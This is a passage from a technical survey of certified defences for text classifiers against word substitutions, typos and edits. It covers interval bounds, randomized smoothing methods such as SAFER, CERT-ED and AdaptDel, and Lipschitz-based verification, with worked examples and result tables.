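Swapping the scores' upper and lower limits in the formula for a weight's upper limit gives the weight's lower limit. If three words each have a score between −1 and 1, every weight lies between 0.06 and 0.79.

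At the end of the network, the limits on the class scores give a worst-case margin:

$$\underline{m}(x) = \ell_y - \max_{c \neq y} u_c$$

If this is positive, the input counts towards certified accuracy.

### A two-word example

In the invented review "good film", "good" may become "fine" or "great" and "film" may become "movie". Each word has a vector with two coordinates. The model subtracts the second coordinate from the first, sums the results for both words, and adds 0.1 to get a score. If the score is positive, the model classifies the review as positive.

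| Word | Vector | First coordinate minus second |
|---|---|---|
| good | (2.0, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| fine | (1.2, 0.9) | 0.3 |
| great | (2.4, 1.2) | 1.2 |
| film | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.1 |
| movie | (0.1, 0.4) | −0.3 |

The scores of the six possible reviews range from 0.1 for "fine movie" to 1.7 for "good film". All six scores are positive, so the model is robust on this input.

IBP fails to prove it. The box for the first word runs from 1.2 to 2.4 in the first coordinate and from 0.5 to 1.2 in the second. The box for the second word runs from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.2 to 0.4. The lowest possible score is therefore

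$$(1.2 - 1.2) + (0.1 - 0.4) + 0.1 = -0.2$$

The error comes from the first word's box. Its worst corner, (1.2, 1.2), combines the first coordinate of "fine" with the second coordinate of "great", and no word has that vector. The worst corner of the second word's box, (0.1, 0.4), is the vector of "movie", so that box adds no error.

Applying the linear map to each candidate word before taking intervals removes the error. The first word then contributes between 0.3 and 1.5 and the second between −0.3 and 0.1, so the lowest possible score is $0.3 - 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.1$, which is the score of "fine movie". The bound is exact because the adversary chooses each word independently and the model adds the words' contributions, so the worst choice for each word gives the worst sentence. The same method works for any operation that treats each word separately, but only up to the first layer that mixes words,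 because after that one would have to run every combination.

Jia and colleagues built this into their networks by passing each pretrained word vector through a learned linear map and a ReLU before drawing the boxes. When they left the map out, or drew the boxes before applying it, they could certify at most 52.2% of the development reviews with a convolutional network. Training can also adjust the map so that the boxes fit the substitutes better. Relative to the spread of the whole vocabulary, the box was smaller than in the original vectors for 78.2% of words with neighbours after robust training, compared with 54.5% after normal training.

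### Training on the upper limit

Because the limits are so loose on a normally trained network, training has to tighten them. Setting the correct class's score to its lower limit and every other score to its upper limit, and then computing the ordinary loss, gives a value $\bar L$ that is at least as large as the robust loss. Jia and colleagues minimise a mixture of this value and the clean loss:

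$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[ (1-\kappa)\, L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \kappa\, \bar L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \Big]$$

Adversarial training uses the worst example a search finds, whereas $\bar L$ can be computed without a search. The interval bounds depend smoothly enough on the parameters for ordinary gradient descent.

Starting with full-sized boxes makes training harder, so Jia and colleagues shrank each box towards the original word's vector by a factor $\epsilon$, which grew from 0 to 1 during training. Using full boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy on development reviews from 72.5% to 67.6% for the convolutional network, and from 68.8% to 46.6% for the simplest network, which averages word vectors. They also raised $\kappa$ gradually, up to 0.8 on reviews, but this turned out to be unnecessary, as the convolutional network did slightly better, at 74.5%, with $\kappa$ fixed.

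### Results on reviews and sentence pairs

Jia and colleagues tested the method on IMDB reviews and on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from another. On SNLI, the adversary could change only the second sentence. They ran the genetic attack for 40 generations on 1,000 random IMDB test reviews and all 9,824 SNLI test pairs. For comparison, they trained the same networks on data that also included four randomly altered copies of each example.

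| Task and network | Certified training: certified | Certified training: under attack | Random copies: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, averaged word vectors | 68.9% | 70.5% | 34.6% |
| IMDB, convolutional | 74.2% | 75.0% | 35.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 63.0% | 64.7% | 33.0% |
| SNLI, summed word vectors | 72.7% | 75.0% | 68.5% |
| SNLI, attention | 72.4% | 73.7% | 70.8% |

On reviews, certified training roughly doubles accuracy under attack for all three networks. On sentence pairs, training on copies with random word substitutions does almost as well under attack as certified training, probably because the second sentences are short. But IBP certified only 1.4% of pairs for the attention network trained on random copies, so its true robust accuracy is as uncertain as that of the networks trained the same way on reviews.

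Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81% on reviews and, for the simple network, from 83% to 79% on sentence pairs. The convolutional network seems to fit the objective poorly. Its clean accuracy on its training reviews was only 86%, below the normal network's accuracy on unseen reviews, and making the convolutional network deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might.

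After certified training, the search could still fool the network by changing a couple of words, but it almost never succeeded by accumulating many changes. Training on random copies didn't have this effect.

Computing the convolutional network's certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than 3 hours. Training with interval bounds takes two to four times as long per pass through the data as standard training, but it is still much faster than running a search at every step.

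### Limiting the number of swaps

Jia and colleagues let the adversary swap every word at once. A box is a poor fit for a threat model that allows only a few swaps, because it can't represent that limit. Even the smallest box containing every sentence with one swap has corners where every word has changed.

Huang and colleagues used a different shape. They write a sentence as one long vector $x$, made of its word or character vectors end to end, and list the $M$ sentences $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ that differ from it by a single swap. For up to $\delta$ swaps, they move each of these points $\delta$ times as far from the original:

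$$z^{(m)} = x + \delta\,\big(p^{(m)} - x\big)$$

The region is the convex hull of $x$ and these $M$ points, which the paper calls a simplex. It contains every sentence with $k \le \delta$ swaps at different positions, because such a sentence is a weighted average of the corners, with weight $1/\delta$ on the corner for each of its $k$ swaps and the remaining $1 - k/\delta$ on $x$. The method passes every corner through the first layer, records the smallest and largest value of each activation, and continues with ordinary IBP.

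The simplex can be tighter or looser than a box, depending on how many swaps the adversary can make. In "good film", changing "good" to "fine" lowers the score by 1.2. With two swaps allowed, the simplex subtracts that drop twice and gives a lower limit of $1.7 - 2.4 = -0.7$, which is looser than the box's. But if a text has 100 words, each with a swap that lowers the score by 0.1, and the adversary can make three swaps, the simplex subtracts 0.3 from the score, while word-by-word limits subtract 10.

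Huang and colleagues trained shallow convolutional networks on short film-review sentences, with up to three keyboard typos or up to three synonym swaps. The robust accuracies come from checking every member of the set:

| Training | Typos: clean | Typos: under attack | Typos: robust | Synonyms: clean | Synonyms: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 84.8% | 69.8% |
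| Random changes | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 85.4% | 71.6% |
| Adversarial, with HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 85.0% | 74.6% |
| Certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 81.7% | 76.5% |

The typo results are the best argument for certified training. Adversarial training looks slightly better than certified training when judged only by the attack, and it reduces clean accuracy less, but its true robust accuracy is 47 points lower. The gap was smaller on news stories with up to two typos, where adversarial training reached 81.6% and certified training 87.1%.

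The case for certified training is much weaker with synonyms. Certified training gained 1.9 points of robust accuracy over adversarial training but lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy. Each sentence had at most 5,136 synonym variants, so a defender could check them all. The advantage of IBP is that it needs only two passes through the network however many swaps the adversary gets, whereas checking every combination of four typos was infeasible.

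With counter-fitted word vectors, which place synonyms closer together, IBP certified up to 33.2% more examples for a normally trained network, but clean accuracy fell slightly.

### Why the limits widen with depth

IBP computes a range for every activation but ignores that all the activations depend on the same words. Suppose a further layer in the example computes the review's score twice and outputs the first copy minus 0.9 times the second. The true output is a tenth of the score, so it is at least 0.01 for all six reviews. IBP uses only the range of each copy, 0.1 to 1.7, so it combines the lowest value of the first with the highest value of the second and gives a lower bound of $0.1 - 0.9 \times 1.7 = -1.43$.

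Real networks repeat this error in every layer. If each activation sums 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, the affine rule multiplies the half-width of the intervals by $100 \times 0.1 = 10$ per layer. Independent changes in the inputs would mostly cancel, so their typical size would be multiplied by only $\sqrt{100} \times 0.1 = 1$. After 12 layers, the depth of BERT-base, the intervals would be $10^{12}$ times wider than at the start. Activation functions reduce this growth somewhat, and training can reduce it a lot, but it is still exponential.

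Attention also loosens the bounds. In the softmax example above, each of the three weights has an upper bound of 0.79. These bounds sum to 2.36, although the actual weights always sum to 1. The next step multiplies these intervals by others.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, tried certified training with IBP on BERT and got no usable result on either of two review datasets, because the bounds became too loose. Sun and Ruan (2023), in *TextVerifier*, give the same reason for not using IBP on models like BERT. Long texts can also loosen the bounds in shallow networks, since an LSTM applies its layer once per word. Jia and colleagues suspect this is why their LSTM trailed the other networks. They did certify an LSTM on all 1,000 test sequences of an artificial task, where it had to tell whether the first and last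 words of a sequence of at most ten words matched while the adversary replaced everything in between.

### Tighter limits and closer synonyms

A linear relaxation keeps more information than an interval because it bounds each activation with two linear functions of the input, one always below the activation and one always above it, rather than with two numbers. In the example with two copies of the score, both copies have the same linear function, so subtracting them gives exactly a tenth of the score and the correct lower limit of 0.01.

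Nonlinear steps need approximating lines. If the input $z$ of a ReLU lies between −0.2 and 2.1, the output never exceeds the straight line through the two endpoints:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{2.1\,(z + 0.2)}{2.3}$$

and never falls below $z$. Some looseness remains, but the method remembers which inputs each activation depends on. It pays for this in time and memory, since every activation now carries a coefficient for every input coordinate.

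*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) introduced the first such method for Transformers, the type of network that includes BERT, with significantly tighter bounds than IBP's. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) also uses linear relaxations during training. It takes its substitution lists from Jia and colleagues and its limit on swaps from Huang and colleagues. Training starts with the linear bounds and shifts gradually to plain IBP, and the final test uses the linear bounds again. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) continues work on this approach.

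Zhao and colleagues avoid the depth problem by using IBP only where the network is shallow. A small convolutional encoder reads the text, and IBP limits how far any substitution can move its output. The system then adds random noise to that output and passes it to BERT. Randomized smoothing, a sampling method, finds a distance the output can move without changing the prediction, and the system certifies the text if IBP's limit is within that distance. This certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews, against 68.60% and 83.81% for a shallow network with IBP alone. Each certificate needs 30,000 noisy samples and holds with 99.9% confidence. Zhao and colleagues didn't filter the substitution lists with a language model, so their adversary had more options, which probably explains why IBP alone scores lower here than the 74.2% of Jia and colleagues.

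Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, shrink the boxes at the source. Before or during IBP training, they adjust the word vectors to minimise, for each word $w$,

$$\Big\|\max_{w' \in S(w)} |v(w) - v(w')|\Big\|_1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\tilde w} \min\big(\|v(w) - v(\tilde w)\|_1,\, \alpha\big) + \alpha$$

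The first term measures how far the box extends from the word. For "good" in the example, it is $0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5$. The second term pushes $M$ randomly chosen words away from the word until they are a distance $\alpha$ from it. Without it, chains of synonyms would pull unrelated words together, as happened when Jia and colleagues merged neighbours.

With this loss, certified accuracy rose from 76.73% to 84.78% on IMDB and from 69.15% to 76.95% on short film-review sentences. The IMDB network must therefore also classify at least 84.78% of unaltered reviews correctly, compared with 81% for the network by Jia and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also used a larger network and careful tuning, which raised the certified accuracy of plain IBP training on IMDB almost nine points above the 67.83% they list for the original method, slightly more than the new loss added.

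Sun and Ruan test substitutions directly instead of computing limits on activations. They run the classifier on every text with one synonym swap, then on every text with two, and so on, until one changes its prediction. This works on any model and gives an exact answer for small numbers of swaps. But a text with 100 replaceable words and eight substitutes each has 800 variants with one swap, 316,800 with two and about 83 million with three, so the method can't replace a proof that covers all combinations.

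### Growth bounds

Another way to limit a model's output is to limit its slope. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* defines a growth bound matrix $\mathcal{M}$ whose entry $\mathcal{M}_{ij}$ is at least as large as the slope of output $i$ with respect to input coordinate $j$, anywhere in the input space. If a substitution changes the coordinates by $\delta_j$, then

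$$|F_i(x + \delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j \mathcal{M}_{ij}\, |\delta_j|$$

In the worked example every slope is 1 or −1, so every entry of $\mathcal{M}$ is 1. The worst swap of "good" moves its coordinates by 0.8 and 0.4, and the worst swap of "film" moves each of its coordinates by 0.2. The lower limit is $1.7 - 1.2 - 0.4 = 0.1$, which is again exact. In a real network the slope varies, so $\mathcal{M}$ has to allow for the steepest slope.

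Training adds the sum of all entries of $\mathcal{M}$ to the loss. For a convolutional layer, each entry is the largest weight that can connect the input coordinate to the output, so the penalty takes little compute. An epoch took 25 seconds for an LSTM, compared with almost five minutes for IBP. On IMDB, the networks kept their clean accuracy of about 90% and scored between 76.3% and 84.3% under three attacks.

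The 84.3% that the paper calls "certified robust accuracy" is accuracy under the particle swarm attack, the highest of the three results. The inequality would support a certificate only if someone carried it through the whole model. For an LSTM, $\mathcal{M}$ covers only one step of the network, not the effect of an early word on the class score through all the later steps. In the BERT experiments, where accuracy under TextFooler reached 90.6%, BERT supplies the input vectors and the penalty applies only to the layers on top. A single swap can change BERT's vectors for every word in the text, and nothing limits the size of that change.

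In June 2026, Bouri and colleagues extended the idea to curvature. They add a tensor $\mathcal{T}$ whose entries limit the second derivatives of the outputs, and prove that

$$|F_i(x + \delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j \mathcal{M}_{ij}\, |\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} \mathcal{T}_{ijk}\, |\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|$$

Adding the second sum can only loosen the certificate, although Bouri and colleagues describe the result as tighter. The first sum is already a valid limit, and the second is never negative. A second-order limit could help if it replaced $\mathcal{M}$, the steepest slope anywhere, with the slope at the text itself, which is often much smaller. The second-order term does work as a training penalty that encourages smoother networks. It has no effect on convolutional networks with ReLU activations, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so they used tanh.

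The choice of denominator also inflates their reported gains over the first-order method. The first-order paper describes attacking a random sample of test texts, including misclassified ones, and its figures reappear unchanged in the new comparison. Multiplying the new figures by clean accuracy puts both on the same footing. These are the results under the particle swarm attack:

| Data and network | First-order | Second-order, as reported | Second-order, over all texts |
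|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 84.3% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Topic questions, convolutional | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Topic questions, LSTM | 68.6% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

The convolutional network's reported improvement of 23.4 points on topic questions becomes a loss of about 10 points, mostly because its clean accuracy fell from 72.8% to 63.3%. Neither the first-order paper nor its successor reports a certified accuracy to compare with the 74.2% of Jia and colleagues.

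## Certifying edits with random deletion, masking and Lipschitz bounds

Interval bounds are too loose to certify a network as deep as BERT. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by running the model on many randomly altered copies of a text and taking the majority answer. The proof depends only on the votes and the rule that produced the copies, so it works for a network of any size. It certifies only the majority-vote classifier, not a single run of the underlying model.

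### From a vote to a guarantee

Suppose each word of a text $x$ is deleted independently with probability $p$, and the remaining words stay in order. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that the model classifies the shortened text correctly. An attacker replaces $r$ words of $x$ to produce $x'$.

Imagine making the same random deletions in both texts. With probability $p^r$, they remove all $r$ altered positions. The two shortened copies are then identical, so the model gives the same answer on both. In the remaining cases, the worst that can happen is that the model is right on every copy of $x$ and wrong on every copy of $x'$. Therefore

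$$\mu(x') \;\ge\; \mu(x) - (1 - p^r)$$

Suppose $p = 0.9$ and the correct class gets 98% of the votes. After six replacements, its share is at least $0.98 - (1 - 0.531) = 0.511$, which is still a majority. After seven, the lower bound is $0.98 - (1 - 0.478) = 0.458$, which no longer guarantees a majority, so the certified radius is six.

Even a unanimous vote would not be enough, since $1 - (1 - 0.478) = 0.478$ is also below one half. The most replacements that can be certified for any text is therefore 3 at a deletion rate of 80%, 6 at 90%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%. A higher rate raises this limit but leaves the model less text to read. At 90%, a film review of 231 words shrinks to about 23.

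Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, a different group from the one that adapted IBP to typos, extended this kind of proof to text classification with any number of classes. Their version compares the winner with the runner-up, whose share can rise by at most $1 - p^r$, so the prediction holds if

$$\mu_1 - \mu_2 > 2\,(1 - p^r)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two shares. If the winner has 90% and the runner-up 2%, this certifies five replacements, while requiring an absolute majority would certify four.

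Random deletion also protects against insertions and removals. If the attacker inserts $a$ words, random deletion removes all of them with probability $p^a$, so the correct share is at least $p^a \mu(x)$. In the example, this again allows six insertions. If the attacker removes $a$ words, random deletion removes the same words from a copy of $x$ with probability $p^a$. The model misclassifies only 2% of all copies of $x$, so it can misclassify at most $0.02/p^a$ of the copies of the altered text, which allows 30 removals. Replacements are the worst case, so a radius of six covers any mixture of six edits.

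The figures for insertions and removals swap when the defender computes the certificate from the received text, which the attacker may already have altered. If the attacker inserted words, the original is the shorter text, so the certificate covers 30 insertions but only six removals.

### How many samples the guarantee needs

Computing $\mu$ exactly is impractical because a text of $n$ words has $2^n$ possible shortened copies. The defender instead samples copies and uses the share that get the correct answer to compute a statistical lower bound on $\mu$. If 98 of 100 copies get the correct answer, $\mu$ is above 0.938 with 95% confidence, which certifies only five replacements. If 980 of 1,000 do, the bound is 0.971, which is enough for six. At 99.9% confidence, the bound from 1,000 copies drops to about 0.962 and the radius falls to five, but 4,000 copies with the same share of correct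 answers raise it back to six.

Huang and colleagues use 1,000 copies to choose the prediction and 4,000 more to certify it at 95% confidence. That is low for a security guarantee, since the proof can be wrong on up to one text in twenty. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses 100,000 copies at 99.9% confidence.

Certifying one IMDB review with the 5,000 copies took 3.3 seconds on one GPU. Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds with interval bounds, although on a far smaller network. Larger models also need more computation, so a method that accepts any model in principle may still be impractical for a large one.

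The model usually needs extra training too. A classifier that has only seen whole reviews may do badly on 23 scattered words, so the defender fine-tunes it on randomly altered texts. The proof holds without this step, but the votes would be closer and the radii smaller.

### Sampling synonyms: SAFER and WordDP

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replace every word with a random draw from a pool of related words. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the pool changes, but the two pools usually overlap. Let $q_i$ be the share of the pool of word $i$ that survives the worst permitted swap. By the same reasoning as for deletion, the correct class's share falls by at most

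$$1 - \prod_{i} q_i$$

where the product runs over the swapped words. If every swap keeps 95 of the 100 words in the pool, ten swaps cost at most $1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$. Ye and colleagues prove that nobody can improve this bound without knowing more about the model than its vote shares.

The proof can cover changes to every word of a review only if most swaps leave the vote unchanged. Ye and colleagues achieve this by linking words through chains of synonyms and building each word's pool from up to 100 of its nearest linked words. When fewer than 100 words are linked together, they all share one pool, so swapping them doesn't change the vote. These pools resemble the merged synonym groups that Jia and colleagues rejected, except that their size is capped, and they can still contain antonyms.

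On IMDB, the method certified 87.35% of reviews with BERT when an attacker could change every word. With a convolutional network, it certified 81.16%, compared with 79.74% for the IBP method of Jia and colleagues on the same synonym lists. On Amazon reviews the gap was larger but both figures were low, at 24.92% for the method and 14.00% for IBP.

The size of the pool sets the price:

| Largest pool | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
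|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 words | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 words | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 words | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Small pools overlap too little to support a proof, while very large pools cause so many words to be replaced with loosely related ones that the network can no longer classify the review.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, take their proof from a technique for protecting individual records in a database. Differential privacy adds randomness to a computation so that changing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$. Their method, WordDP, treats the sentence as the database and its words as the records. If the expected score of every class can change by at most that factor when the attacker swaps up to $L$ words, the prediction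 is safe whenever

$$\text{score of the winner} > e^{2\varepsilon} \times \text{score of the runner-up}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the top class needs about 2.7 times the runner-up's score. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes this condition easier to meet but requires more noise, which lowers accuracy.

WordDP draws altered sentences uniformly and gives greater weight to those that barely change the model's output. In principle it should favour such sentences when sampling, but that would mean running the model on every possible sentence. Uniform sampling takes one run per sample plus one for the original text. Wang and colleagues report that WordDP certifies more than 30 times faster than the previous state of the art.

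The proof assumes that all the synonyms of a word have the same synonym list. Nearest-neighbour lists don't satisfy this, and enforcing it would put "good" and "bad" in the same list again.

### Masking words: RanMASK

RanMASK, introduced by Zeng, Xu and colleagues in 2023, hides a fixed share of the words behind a mask symbol. As with deletion, the model receives the same input from the original and altered texts when the masks cover every altered position. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's synonym list, because a substitute can be any string. This also covers typos, and several typos in one word count as one change.

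Masking keeps the length of the text and the position of each word, which helps on short texts. On news stories averaging 38 words, RanMASK with 90% of the words hidden had a median radius of four replacements at 92.4% clean accuracy, while CERT-ED had a median radius of three edits at 91.7%. On the longer IMDB reviews, hiding 95% of the words reduced RanMASK to 50% accuracy, which is chance, while CERT-ED kept 85.6% with the same share deleted. Huang and colleagues suspect that long runs of mask symbols confuse the model.

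Preserving positions also makes the scheme vulnerable to insertions. A single inserted word shifts every word after it, so the masked copies no longer match and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Four kinds of noise: Text-CRS

Text-CRS adds a different kind of noise for each of four word-level attacks:

| Attack | Noise | What the radius measures |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym swaps | Random synonyms, with closer ones more likely | How far down the synonym lists the attacker goes, summed over words |
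| Reordering | Random shuffling | Total number of places that words move |
| Insertion | Shuffling plus Gaussian noise on the word vectors | Places moved, and distance between vectors |
| Deletion | Shuffling plus random blanking of words | Places moved, and number of words blanked |

For example, with a radius of 200 for synonym swaps on a 50-word text, the attacker can replace each word with any of its four closest synonyms.

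On IMDB with BERT and low noise, Zhang and colleagues report certified accuracies of 89.6% for swaps, 92.2% for reordering, 90.8% for insertion and 91.4% for deletion. SAFER reached 86.4% for swaps in the same test. These figures are close to the unsmoothed model's clean accuracy of 91.5% because they seem to count every text with a certificate, however small its radius. More noise allows a larger radius, but it reduced certified accuracy for swaps to 78.8%, below the 84.0% of Zhao and colleagues' method.

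The certificates for insertion and deletion cover much less than their names suggest. If an attacker deletes the first word of a text that fills the model's input of $n$ words, the other $n-1$ words each move one place. Text-CRS represents the deleted word as a blank that moves $n-1$ places to the end, so the total movement is $2(n-1)$. But the shuffling noise can certify a total movement of at most $n$, even if the vote is unanimous. Huang and colleagues conclude that no text longer than two words is guaranteed against one deletion at an arbitrary position.

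A deletion near the end moves fewer words and may be covered. A short text followed by padding probably also fares better, since the limit depends on the padded length. Insertions have an additional problem because the certified distance between word vectors is smaller than the largest distance between two words, so the attacker can insert a word too far away for the certificate to cover.

### Deleting words: CERT-ED and AdaptDel

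Deletion noise doesn't need this bookkeeping, because the shortened copies of two texts can match even when the texts differ in length. CERT-ED therefore covers arbitrary insertions, deletions and replacements of words. Splitting "film" into "fi lm" counts as two edits, one replacement and one insertion.

How many edits it can certify depends heavily on the task. These are clean accuracy and median radius for a RoBERTa classifier at three deletion rates:

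| Texts | No smoothing | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 93.5% | 88.3%, radius 2 | 85.6%, radius 3 | 68.0%, radius 6 |
| Spam emails | 98.0% | 97.8%, radius 6 | 97.8%, radius 10 | 84.2%, radius 25 |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.3%, radius 6 | 96.1%, radius 10 | 86.9%, radius 19 |

Spam and unreliable news leave signs throughout a text, so a random tenth of the words is enough to recognise them, whereas a review's sentiment can depend on one adjective or a "not". At a deletion rate of 90%, the median certified radius for spam and news is six, the maximum possible at that rate, so the deletion rate limits the certificate more than the model does.

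A certified radius of two edits in a 231-word review is small compared with TextFooler's successful attacks on IMDB, which changed about 6% of the words, or roughly 14. Smoothing still helps beyond the certified radius, since accuracy under TextFooler rose from 8% to 54% with CERT-ED and to 53% with RanMASK. But Huang and colleagues counted an attack as failed if it had not succeeded within ten minutes, so a longer search might find more successes.

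Huang and colleagues also compare methods by the number of texts inside the certified region, which is up to $10^{10}$ times as large for CERT-ED as for RanMASK. This factor corresponds to only one or two extra edits, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, one more permitted edit typically multiplies the number of texts by several million.

*AdaptDel*, which builds on CERT-ED, removes part of the ceiling by deleting more words from longer texts. For a text of $|x|$ words, the rate is

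$$\max\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{|x|}\right)$$

so the model reads about $k$ words of any long text. For IMDB, $p_{\min}$ is 0.9 and $k$ is 23. A review of 460 words loses 95% of them, which raises its ceiling from 6 edits to about 13.

Inserting a word complicates the proof because it changes the length and therefore the deletion rate, so two texts can produce the same shortened copy with different probabilities. The method assumes the least favourable model that fits the observed votes, one whose correct answers fall on the copies that the altered text is least likely to produce. It repeats the calculation for every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements within the radius. These calculations take under 5% of the running time, and because the model reads shorter texts, certifying an IMDB review takes 2.9 seconds instead of 3.3.

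A second version, AdaptDel+, groups training texts by length and searches for the best $k$ in each group, which takes 8 to 12 hours per dataset on one graphics processor. These are clean accuracy and mean radius, with CERT-ED and AdaptDel set to 90%:

| Texts | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five classes | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB reviews | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
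| Spam emails | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

The paper's largest gain, up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts in the median certified region, comes from the last two rows, and most of it disappears against a better-tuned baseline. With a fixed deletion rate of 95%, CERT-ED had a median region of $10^{67}$ texts for spam and $10^{61}$ for unreliable news, compared with $10^{73}$ and $10^{67}$ for AdaptDel+. CERT-ED's clean accuracy was about a point higher on both. Adapting the rate to the length still seems useful, but the benefit is probably closer to one edit than to seven.

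On IMDB, the smoothing methods compare as follows:

| Method | Set it covers | Clean accuracy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER, convolutional network | Any number of listed synonym swaps | 88.1% | 81.2% certified |
| SAFER, BERT | The same | Not reported | 87.4% certified |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | Replacement by any word | 86.9% | Median of 2 replacements |
| CERT-ED, 90% deleted | Any word edits | 88.3% | Median of 2 edits |
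| AdaptDel, 90% or more deleted | Any word edits | 88.0% | Mean of 2.9 edits |

SAFER's guarantee holds even if an attacker changes every word, but only if each replacement comes from its synonym lists. CERT-ED's guarantee covers any kind of edit, including adding a "not" that reverses the meaning of a review, but only a couple of edits per text. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so the better choice depends on what the attacker is likely to do.

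### Lipschitz bounds: a proof from one run

Smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee and needs thousands of runs. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, give up the freedom to use any model in exchange for a certain proof from a single run. Their method, LipsLev, limits how much one character edit can change the model's margin. If that limit, the Lipschitz constant, is $G$, then

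$$|m(x) - m(x')| \le G \cdot d(x, x')$$

where $d$ is the edit distance in characters. A text with a margin of 2.3 and $G = 1$ keeps its label under any two edits, because two edits can lower the margin by at most 2. The growth bounds described earlier also limit a model's slope, but they measure distance between word vectors, which has no natural meaning when the two texts differ in length.

LipsLev finds $G$ by multiplying one constant per layer. Inside the network, a text is a list of vectors, so the method needs an edit distance for such lists. It uses one in which leaving out a vector costs its length and matching two vectors costs the distance between them. For a network with one convolutional layer, whose outputs the model adds up over all positions, this gives

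$$G = \|w_y - w_c\| \cdot M(K) \cdot M(E)$$

$M(E)$ is the largest change that one edit can make to the input vectors. An insertion or deletion can change them by at most the length of the longest character vector, and a replacement by at most the greatest distance between two character vectors. $M(K)$ sums the sizes of the convolutional filter's weights over its positions, because one character affects several outputs. The last factor is the difference between the final weights of the correct class $y$ and the rival class $c$.

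On a normally trained network, the constant $G$ is too large to be useful. For short film-review sentences, networks with constants between 129 and 2,850 reached 86% to 89% accuracy, but the method verified none of the sentences. Adding a penalty on $G$ to the loss either left $G$ too high or produced a model that gave almost every input the same label. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer by its constant throughout training, which keeps $G$ at or below 1. The method could then verify some sentences, but accuracy on the film reviews fell to between 63% and 67%.

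They compared four ways of testing the same network on news stories from AG-News, which it classified with 74.80% clean accuracy:

| Test | One edit | Two edits | Time per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer, an attack | 62.20% | 46.47% | 7.3 s |
| Running the model on every altered text | 62.07% | Too slow | 29.1 s |
| Interval bounds | 29.10% | Not supported | 31.5 s |
| LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% | 0.01 s |

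The exact check finds that 62.07% of the stories are robust to one edit, and LipsLev fails to certify more than a third of these. Its Lipschitz constant is calculated as if the worst possible edit always hit the most sensitive part of the network. For two edits, robust accuracy could lie between 13.93% and 46.47%.

The bounds were much tighter on long fake-news articles. One version of the network had 98% clean accuracy, and at two edits it had 75.33% verified accuracy and 79.33% accuracy under attack, though Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested only 50 articles. On IMDB, the best version had 74.57% clean accuracy, with verified accuracy of 31.37% at one edit and 5.90% at two.

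Smoothing loses far less accuracy than LipsLev on AG-News. With 80% of the words deleted, CERT-ED kept 93.3% clean accuracy and had a median radius of two word edits, so about half the stories were certified against two such edits. Two character edits that leave the spaces alone change at most two words, so this guarantee covers most of what LipsLev verifies at distance two. LipsLev's advantages are speed and certainty, which may matter to a service that classifies millions of messages and can accept a weaker model.

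LipsLev doesn't yet extend to Transformers. One character edit can change several of the tokens a Transformer receives, and no existing method bounds that change. Feeding in characters directly avoids the tokenizer, but Transformers do poorly on character-level classification. Standard attention layers also have no finite Lipschitz constant, so extending LipsLev would require changing the network or finding a bound that holds only near a given text.

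## When the attacker's words are not on the defender's list

Interval bounds and SAFER certify a text against every combination of words on the defender's substitution lists, but not against any other word. Ye and colleagues found that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 91% to 20.1%. They had certified 87.35% of the reviews for their smoothed BERT, so they reasoned that it must keep at least that accuracy under the same attack. This follows only if TextFooler picks its words from SAFER's lists, which contain neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, but the published version of TextFooler accepts neighbours down to 0.7.

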